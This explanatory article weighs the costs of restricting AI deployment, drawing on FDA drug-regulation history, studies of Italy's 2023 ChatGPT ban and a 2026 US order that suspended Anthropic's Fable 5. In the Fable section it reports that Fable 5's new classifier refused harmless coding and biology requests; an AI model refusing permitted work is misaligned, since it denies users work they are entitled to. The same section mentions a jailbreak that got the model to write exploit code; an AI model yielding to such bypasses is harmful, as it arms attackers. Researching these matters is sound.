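# The costs of restricting AI deployment, and how they are weighed against the benefits

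## What a restriction costs and how the cost is counted

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often limit what an AI system may do or who may use it. Some of these limits follow an accident. Others are precautionary restrictions, which limit the release or use of an AI system because it might cause harm, before anyone has shown that it does. A precautionary restriction can prevent injuries, fraud or worse, but it also withholds whatever good the system would have done in the meantime.

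Restrictions differ in how much they take away. A ban removes a product or a use entirely, and a delay removes it temporarily. Under limited access, only some users get the system, such as vetted companies, or doctors but not patients. Developers also build safeguards into the product, such as filters that block requests on dangerous subjects. The product stays on sale, but users lose a little when the filter blocks a harmless request. Requirements to test a system or report accidents don't directly withhold anything, but they cost money and take staff time, and a small firm may drop a product because of them.

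The forgone benefit of a restriction is the good the system would have done, minus what people got from the next-best substitute. This loss is small for someone who switches to another chatbot, but someone with no alternative loses nearly everything the system offered.

### Two errors

People deciding whether to restrict an AI system can make two kinds of error. They can over-restrict, blocking a system whose benefits exceed its harms, or under-restrict, allowing one whose harms exceed its benefits. The harm from over-restriction is harder to notice, because most of the people a blocked product would have helped never learn that they missed anything. When a product injures someone, there is an identifiable patient or customer, a date and a company to blame.

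Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, did not approve it, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer there, judged the testing inadequate. American doctors had still received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and ten women who took them early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials on people, and removed the deadline by which the agency had to reject a drug or let it through.

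In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman described the pressures on the FDA. Injured patients and grieving families can testify before Congress about a harmful drug, but nobody can trace a particular death to a drug that came late. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that his staff had given up counting the hearings that criticised an approval, and could not find one in the agency's history that examined a failure to approve. Officials therefore have a reason to delay approval. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and agency staff told Seidman this was due to the power of a single very suspicious reviewer.

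The preference for visible victims sometimes works against caution. Societies spend far more per life saved on rescuing trapped miners than on making mines safer. The same bias produces too little protection when the victims of under-restriction are anonymous, as when a deployment slightly raises everyone's risk of fraud.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, describes a similar asymmetry for AI. The harms of being unprepared for powerful systems are vivid, and people can attribute them to somebody, while the costs of too much precaution are diffuse and slow. These costs include compliance bills that large firms absorb more easily than start-ups, obstacles to open-source development, limits on defensive uses, and research that nobody began. The RAND team also warn that people can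 defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. It is just as easy to exaggerate the losses from precaution when nobody can count them.

### The net value of a delay

A simple sum keeps both sides in view:

**net value of a delay = expected harm avoided − forgone benefit − cost of compliance**

The expected harm avoided is the probability of the harm, times its size, times the share of it that the delay would prevent. That last factor is easy to forget. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who hold that the 1962 amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. If they are right, preventing another disaster of the same kind should count for little among the law's benefits, even though the first was terrible.

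The three terms also need a common unit. For deaths, US practice uses the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which is the sum a society is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Many people find this repugnant. Seidman records an FDA witness objecting at Senate hearings in 1973 that he had no way to price a human life or a baby's missing limbs. A decision still requires a comparison, though it can avoid dollars by weighing injuries from a product against injuries from its absence.

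In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI tool would help a million people claim $100 million in tax refunds in a year. It has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would expose their records and do $400 million of damage. Delaying release for a year of testing would give a 75% chance of catching the flaw if it exists, so the delay avoids an expected $30 million of harm (0.10 × $400 million × 0.75). The tests cost $5 million. During the delay, people can use an older program, and the two columns differ only in how good that program is.

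| $ million | Good substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | 30 | 30 |
| Good the AI tool would have done | 100 | 100 |
| Good people get from the older program | 80 | 50 |
| Forgone benefit | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of compliance | 5 | 5 |
| **Net value of the delay** | **+5** | **−25** |

The AI tool and its dangers are the same across the columns, but the delay goes from worthwhile to harmful. Society should wait only if the older program delivers more than $75 million.

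Real disputes are often about this line of the table. In the early 1970s British doctors could prescribe two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that American doctors could not. The FDA's defenders replied that Americans had a viable alternative in a related drug, propranolol. That may have been true for most patients, but some people with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate propranolol and could take the other two. An average across all patients would have hidden the loss to this group. The forgone benefit was also smaller than it looked at the time, because further side effects of the British drugs were discovered only after doctors there had been using them. A substitute can also carry its own dangers. If people who cannot get a tested tool turn to an untested one, the delay prevents less harm than intended.

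### Waiting for information

Delay can also allow time to gather information, which is most useful when a decision is hard to reverse. A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone can download and run it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open-weight model has an 80% chance of doing $100 million of good and a 20% chance of doing $300 million of harm. Releasing it today has an expected value of $20 million (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300). Waiting a year reduces the potential good by $10 million. But if tests during that year show whether the model would do good or harm, the developer can release it only if it would do good, and the expected value rises to $72 million (0.8 × 90). Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value".

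If the tests reveal nothing, the developer faces the same gamble a year later, now worth $12 million (0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300), so the wait has cost $8 million and brought no benefit. It would also have brought no benefit if the tests had given clear results but no result could have changed the decision. A wait might still be useful if other people spend it preparing, for example by repairing vulnerable software, but that gain should be counted under harm avoided, and somebody has to do the repairs.

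The calculation changes again if the developer can reverse a release. If it keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw a bad one after $30 million of harm, releasing today is worth $74 million (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30), slightly more than waiting for perfect tests. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell wanted something similar for medicines, which would be released earlier but at first only to doctors and institutions equipped to watch for side effects. Sarma and colleagues advise AI planners to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider a policy. They are wary of tripwires that set off an automatic response, because thresholds are hard to specify beforehand and people dispute what crossing one means.

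### The developer's sum and society's

A developer that decides for itself when to release calculates differently, because it receives only part of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. For the tax tool with the good substitute, a year's delay is worth $5 million to society. Suppose the developer would earn $20 million from sales in that year, and courts would make it pay for a tenth of any damage. Delay would save it $3 million in expected damages but cost it $25 million in lost sales and testing, so it will release without waiting.

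The opposite error occurs if the developer gives the tool away and must pay for all the damage. Delay then saves it $30 million and costs it $5 million, so it will hold the tool back even when the substitute is poor and society loses $25 million by waiting. Competition adds a further distortion, since a firm that delays may permanently lose customers to a rival whose product serves them almost as well.

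How far reputation and lawsuits close this gap is an empirical question. Seidman thought they closed too little of it for prescription drugs, because doctors choose the drug, patients bear the consequences, and neither can easily check what the manufacturer tells them. He noted that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States.

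### Measuring a benefit that nobody received

The best-known attempt to quantify over-restriction is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a compound nobody had sold before. American companies introduced 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug amendments, he fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 that related the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He then applied the equation to the later years and got about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

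He then valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. Because he estimated demand for new drugs relative to old ones, the figure already accounted for existing substitutes. The new drugs introduced in a given year yielded $51.9 million of surplus annually before 1962 and $9.9 million afterwards. Since a useful drug keeps providing benefits year after year, he treated the $42 million difference as permanent and discounted it at 10% a year, which gave a loss of $420 million for every year the law was in force.

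Peltzman weighed this loss against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, doctors should have abandoned the new drugs after trying them, but the drugs' average market share was 8.3% both one year and four years after launch. After adjustments, he estimated the lost surplus at $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million for weaker price competition. The savings on ineffective drugs were at most $100–150 million, and probably less than half that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on Americans' prescription spending.

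Peltzman's harshest conclusion was that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data, because the law had cut good and bad drugs alike. This fits poorly with one of his own checks, in which he used American Medical Association ratings to class 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful, against 9 of 94 from the later period. He answered that waste, measured in dollars, took about the same share of the surplus in both periods. The article also leaves out safety, which Peltzman covered in a companion study. He found no significant safety gain from the amendments, but according to Seidman the study relied on highly speculative estimates.

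Peltzman faced the problem of invisible victims when he discussed his study in the Senate. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that nobody had developed. Wardell, who could name drugs, had more success. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some medicines sold only abroad offered real gains, though he still opposed repeal.

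The more serious reply was that new drugs might have dwindled after 1962 for reasons other than the law: chemists had already made the easy discoveries, safety tests had grown more elaborate, and thalidomide itself had frightened companies and doctors. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's method attributed the effects of all these changes to the law. For comparison they chose Britain, which had shared the other changes but not the amendments.

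Their comparison is an early example of two methods that recur in research on AI. A natural experiment is an outside event that changes access or rules for some people and not others, so that researchers can compare the outcomes. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change over time in the unaffected group from the change over the same period in the affected group. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per million dollars of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States, from 0.232 to 0.039, and a little under threefold in Britain, from 0.408 to 0.144. Dividing the American drop by the British one leaves a factor of about two that causes common to both countries do not explain. With fuller statistical models, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the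 total rise. So the law did slow innovation, but Peltzman was probably wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the event. Britain was an imperfect control because it tightened its own rules in 1963, and because British firms that hoped to sell in America had to bear American costs. Both facts make the estimate too low, if anything. A more serious weakness is that the British figures begin only in 1960, so nobody can check whether the two countries had followed the same trend before the law changed. To tell whether a higher cost per drug harmed patients, one would also have to know what the missing drugs would have done for them.

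AI restrictions have allowed cleaner comparisons, because access to an online system can end overnight in one place and continue elsewhere. Researchers have applied these methods to two such cut-offs: the month in 2023 when Italy had no access to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and the 19 days in 2026 when a US order took Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline.

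## Italy's month without ChatGPT, 2023

ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italians lost access to it. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses the next day. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) reported that the Garante's president had issued the order alone, under an emergency procedure, and that it would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

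Ten days before the restriction, a bug in ChatGPT had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reports two broader complaints from the Garante, that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and that it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. The restriction was therefore only partly precautionary, since a leak had already happened and the authority believed OpenAI was breaking the law. The authority applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the EU AI Act was still a draft.

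In April the authority said it would suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's notice *ChatGPT*. Access returned on 28 April. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people in the EU a form for refusing the use of their personal data in training. OpenAI had also added an age check to keep out children under 13.

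### The 50% figure

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results on the block's effects on 20 April 2023, while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their difference-in-differences analysis found that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

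"Output" here meant releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published at least one. The ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, which is the 50% fall. The Italian sample included only about 960 such developers, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over two days. Because the numbers are so small, the data are compatible with a true fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in these developers' total activity or in the amount of code they submitted, and no effect on developers who listed no organisation.

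They suspected that developers had lost the time looking for ways around the block. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than data from other EU countries predicted for Italy. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymising network, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. These figures show that Italians wanted to evade the block and that some probably managed it. But they cover the whole population, so they cannot show that the developers who stopped publishing releases were setting up VPNs.

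### The paper that replaced it

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) withdrew their earlier headline result. They state that their new paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, supersedes the old one. Almost every part of the design is different.

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,193 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
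| Working days compared | Two before, two after | Four before, four after |
| Main outcome | Publishing a release | Any output, such as submitting code or closing an issue |
| How developers are divided | With or without an organisation | Account opened before 2017, or later |

The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers (those with older accounts), though they closed fewer issues, the bug reports and small tasks attached to a project. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect shrank later in the week.

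The change in the outcome measured probably matters most. Developers produced some output on 23% of days, about ten times as often as they published releases, so a few events can no longer change the result much. The 2024 paper includes releases in one broad measure but does not report them separately, so readers cannot tell whether the original fall in releases would have held up in the larger sample.

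Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT may have helped beginners because its answers at the time were unreliable. In a test they cite, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners may have been wasting hours on faulty code. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The GitHub records do not show who was using it, so Kreitmeir and Raschky cannot separate these explanations.

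The beginners' gain is uncertain. Researchers who test many outcomes in several groups will find some "effects" by chance. After a correction for this, the evidence that beginners produced more was borderline on one definition of output and weaker on the other two. The evidence for a higher acceptance rate remained strong after the correction. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also ran the same comparison for the week before the ban, when they should have found no effect, and the acceptance rate of Italian beginners fell by about half as much as it later rose. Some of the rise could be a recovery from an unusually bad week.

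There are also signs that the ban hurt experienced developers. When the economists compared Italians with foreigners working on the same projects, the experienced Italians' chance of producing output on a given day fell by about a fifth. Overall, the 2024 paper suggests that the ban had small effects in both directions in its first week and is very unlikely to have halved Italian programmers' output.

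The 50% figure still circulates because the paper reporting it came out first, during the ban, and its abstract describes a fall in "output" without mentioning releases. The replacement has a different title, so readers of the first paper may never learn of it. IDEAS, a catalogue of economics research, lists the 2023 version by Kreitmeir and Raschky in three working-paper series.

### A longer study with the opposite result

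*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. It matched Italians to similar foreign users and counted the projects each person started, the code they submitted and the changes they proposed. By this measure, the ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%. Productivity fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Any loss among more experienced users was too small to distinguish from zero.

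This contradicts the finding that beginners did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days misses effects that build up over a cycle of coding, testing and feedback. Their weekly estimates don't support this explanation. The largest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days studied in the 2024 paper. The next two weeks showed little change, and the fourth showed a fall of 7.4%. Measuring how much work developers did, rather than whether they did any, doesn't explain the conflict either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and beginners still did better without ChatGPT. The remaining possible explanations are different comparison countries, different rules for choosing users, and a narrower definition of a novice, and a result that changes sign with choices like these is a weak basis for policy.

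Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT increased "knowledge sharing" (reviewing code, reporting issues and joining discussions) by 9.6%. They got that figure by comparing the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. During the ban itself, knowledge sharing hardly changed. If ChatGPT had been increasing it, knowledge sharing should have dropped in April and returned to its old level in May. Their third result, that developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, fits the expected pattern better but is statistically weak.

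The two teams also disagree about which substitutes developers had. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, as still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, so neither would have been an ordinary substitute in April 2023. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. The difference is too small to be sure of, but it is in the direction one would expect if some developers had switched to Copilot. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few people switched.

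All of these numbers count people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN as banned, which makes the ban look less harmful than a complete loss of access would be. Bonabi and colleagues reran their analysis using only the first week, when they assumed VPN use was minimal, and got similar results. But search data suggest that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, so VPN use may not have been minimal that week.

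### What investors thought

Share prices offer another way to estimate the cost, because they respond to expected losses before anyone can measure output. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a working paper from Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore. It compared 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain, and classed information companies and professional, scientific and technical firms as highly exposed to AI. During the ban, shares in the exposed Italian firms lost 8.7% relative to those of their foreign counterparts. Shares in small and young firms also did about 7% worse than those in large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

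The 8.7% is too large to reflect only a month of lost work. A share price reflects all the profits that investors expect a firm to make. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, even a company that earned nothing in April should have lost less than 1% of its value. Investors may have feared years of stricter rules in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, since they saw no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Other bad news about Italian technology firms could also have contributed. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed industries fell 1.5% behind the rest in the three days after the announcement and 5.5% behind by the end of the ban, but the longer period includes more unrelated news.

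Their comparison of financial analysts is more convincing, because it compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad, who still had ChatGPT, covering the same Italian firm. The likelihood that the analysts in Italy issued a forecast in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to those abroad. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on this evidence, and its abstract gives no figure for share prices. It also reports that the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI use during the ban, and that forecasts became less accurate. Gaps between buying and selling prices also widened, which usually means investors are less sure what a share is worth.

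In Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, an article from his university, Jeremy Bertomeu drew on the working paper to criticise the Garante for acting without consulting the people affected or weighing costs against benefits. The complaint about consultation seems fair, given that one official issued the order. But a cost-benefit analysis would have been hard in March 2023, when nobody had measured what ChatGPT was worth to Italians. It would also have needed a value for privacy, which none of these studies tries to estimate.

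### What the ban did for privacy

The block gave Italians modest direct protection. For four weeks, those who respected it typed nothing new into ChatGPT. It did not stop the March leak, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug that caused it.

The larger gain came from the pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI made its changes within a month, and its form for opting out of training was available across the EU, so people in countries that never lost ChatGPT benefited too. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the block. OpenAI immediately told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations during April. An order with a deadline and the threat of a fine might have produced the same forms without cutting anyone off, though perhaps more slowly. The value of the opt-outs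 also depends on how many people used them, and none of the studies of the ban measured that.

The legal question behind the order remains unsettled. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It had concluded that the company trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform users (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). A Rome court annulled that decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The changes OpenAI made in April 2023 are therefore the clearest privacy result of the affair.

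### From April 2023 to longer bans and newer models

The studies cover tens of thousands of people, but they all rely on a single country that lost access, a weakness that larger samples cannot fix. Both GitHub studies calculate their margins of error as if each developer were a separate test of the ban, yet anything else that affected Italian programmers that month would have affected many of them together. Easter may have been one such influence, since the ban began in the week before it. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published margins of error.

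The studies also measure the average effect of the order on everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of Italian developers were using it and none evaded the block, an average loss of 6.4% would mean that each user lost about 19%. If only a tenth were using it, each would have lost 64%, which is hard to believe for a four-month-old chatbot. Without knowing how many people used ChatGPT, one cannot calculate its value to a user from the average loss.

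A longer ban could cost less per week than this one, because people would have time to find substitutes or set up a VPN, and firms could reorganise their work. But it could also cost more. Many Italians expected ChatGPT to return soon and may have postponed tasks that could not have waited a year, and slower learning would matter more over time. The GitHub data cover only public projects, many of them unpaid, so they provide little evidence about private code at companies, many of which forbid employees to use VPNs at work.

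The results are even harder to apply to current models. The benefit to beginners, if it was real, probably came from losing a tool that was wrong about half the time on programming questions, and newer models are much more accurate. They also carry out whole tasks that programmers in 2023 did by hand, with occasional advice from a chatbot. Both changes should make losing access more harmful to people who rely on AI, though better substitutes should reduce the harm. The 19 days in 2026 when Fable 5 was offline are a more relevant test.

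## The US order that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that these provisions do not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models by letter.

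Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, before the voluntary scheme existed. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and has filters that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work, as it had with an earlier version in April.

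The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Export-control law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses, as OpenAI had done for Italy in 2023, would therefore not have been enough. A Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, whom the order covered, could still have used the models, while an American in Paris would have been blocked unnecessarily. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that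 the order took effect immediately. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Before the order, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. One of the order's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm saw a factual basis for worrying about those services, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner in every country.

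### The dispute over the danger

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, who had previously run AI policy at the White House, gave the fullest public defence of the government. According to the summary in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

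Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company described the flaws as minor and already known, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. According to test results Anthropic published later, three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

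If those results are right, the order prevented little of the harm described in the Amazon report, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same with another model. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and its comparison covered only the examples in the report. A more persistent attacker might have used the method to reach abilities that weaker models lack, though Anthropic found no sign of this. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing centre, had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

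### Clearance in stages

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the order for more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). No export order covered GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined a similar request. The wider release followed in July.

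Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, with staff and computing power to help them.

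Fable 5 was more restricted when it came back, so the episode kept affecting legitimate use after the 19 days were over. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it stopped the reported jailbreak over 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions too, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Those complaints don't establish how common the problem was.

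### Did programmers get less done?

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, and merging it adds the change. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model involved. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days, and compared them with 8,908 whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

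The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua used difference-in-differences to compare Fable users' average merge rate over the two periods when they had the model (9–12 June and 2–15 July) with their rate during the suspension.

The order changed which model people used. Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, and three-quarters of those opened during the suspension listed Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of problems from real software projects, Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%. Yet access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. At the top of that range, Fable 5 would have led to about one extra merge for every 23 pull requests.

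| Outcome | Change with Fable 5 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| The same, for each pull request that used Fable 5 | +2.7 | −2.6 to +8.0 |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Merged within seven days, including pull requests that name no model | +0.5 | −2.3 to +3.3 |
| The same, giving each developer equal weight | +3.6 | +0.1 to +7.1 |

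Hua found a statistically significant gain in only one version of the merge-rate estimate, the one in the last row. Hua tried many versions, so one such result could easily be chance.

The Fable users didn't slow down either. They each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts. To check the main result, Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

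Merge rates are a crude measure of productivity, because nearly all of this work was going to be merged anyway. The Fable users had merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week before the launch. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, programmers merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no recorded approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows mainly that the programmer was satisfied. If a job took three hours with Opus 4.8 and would have taken one with Fable 5, the merge rate would be the same. The share merged within an hour had more room to improve, since it started at about 74%. It didn't change, but the interval around that estimate is wide.

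Opus 4.8 was also a good substitute. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tools work that the older model could already do. The result is a reasonable estimate of what people doing routine programming lost, which was only the difference between two strong models. It cannot be used to estimate the effect of losing AI altogether, which the studies of Italy's ban tried to measure.

One of Hua's checks makes the small effect less certain. The Fable users had no access to the model before its launch or during the suspension, so their merge rate relative to the comparison group should have been about the same in both periods. It was 2.6 points lower before the launch, a gap that may be due to chance but is larger than the main effect. If the baseline is the weeks before the launch instead of the suspension, Hua's figures imply that Fable 5 raised the merge rate by about 4 points.

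The sample is also unusual, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable users who opened pull requests during the suspension, 84 opened any that credited Claude, so the main estimate relies on a small part of their work. The users had also had Fable 5 for at most three days, which was too short to reorganise their work around it. Losing a tool after a year of daily use could be much more disruptive.

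When Fable 5 came back, it appeared in only 27% of these developers' pull requests, or about 41% of those that named a model. Many developers may have decided that Opus 4.8 was good enough. But Anthropic was also limiting subscribers to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and the new classifier was sending more requests to Opus 4.8. Even the original filters had hurt performance on some tasks. Hua notes that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, safety refusals sent a fifth of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points.

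### Losses outside GitHub

The organisations using Mythos 5 had a poorer substitute. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The organisations cleared on 26 June had lost it for two weeks, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the United States and abroad. Nobody knows how many flaws went unfound in that time. How much the delay matters depends on how soon attackers get comparable tools. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because attackers can do a lot of damage before the repairs are finished.

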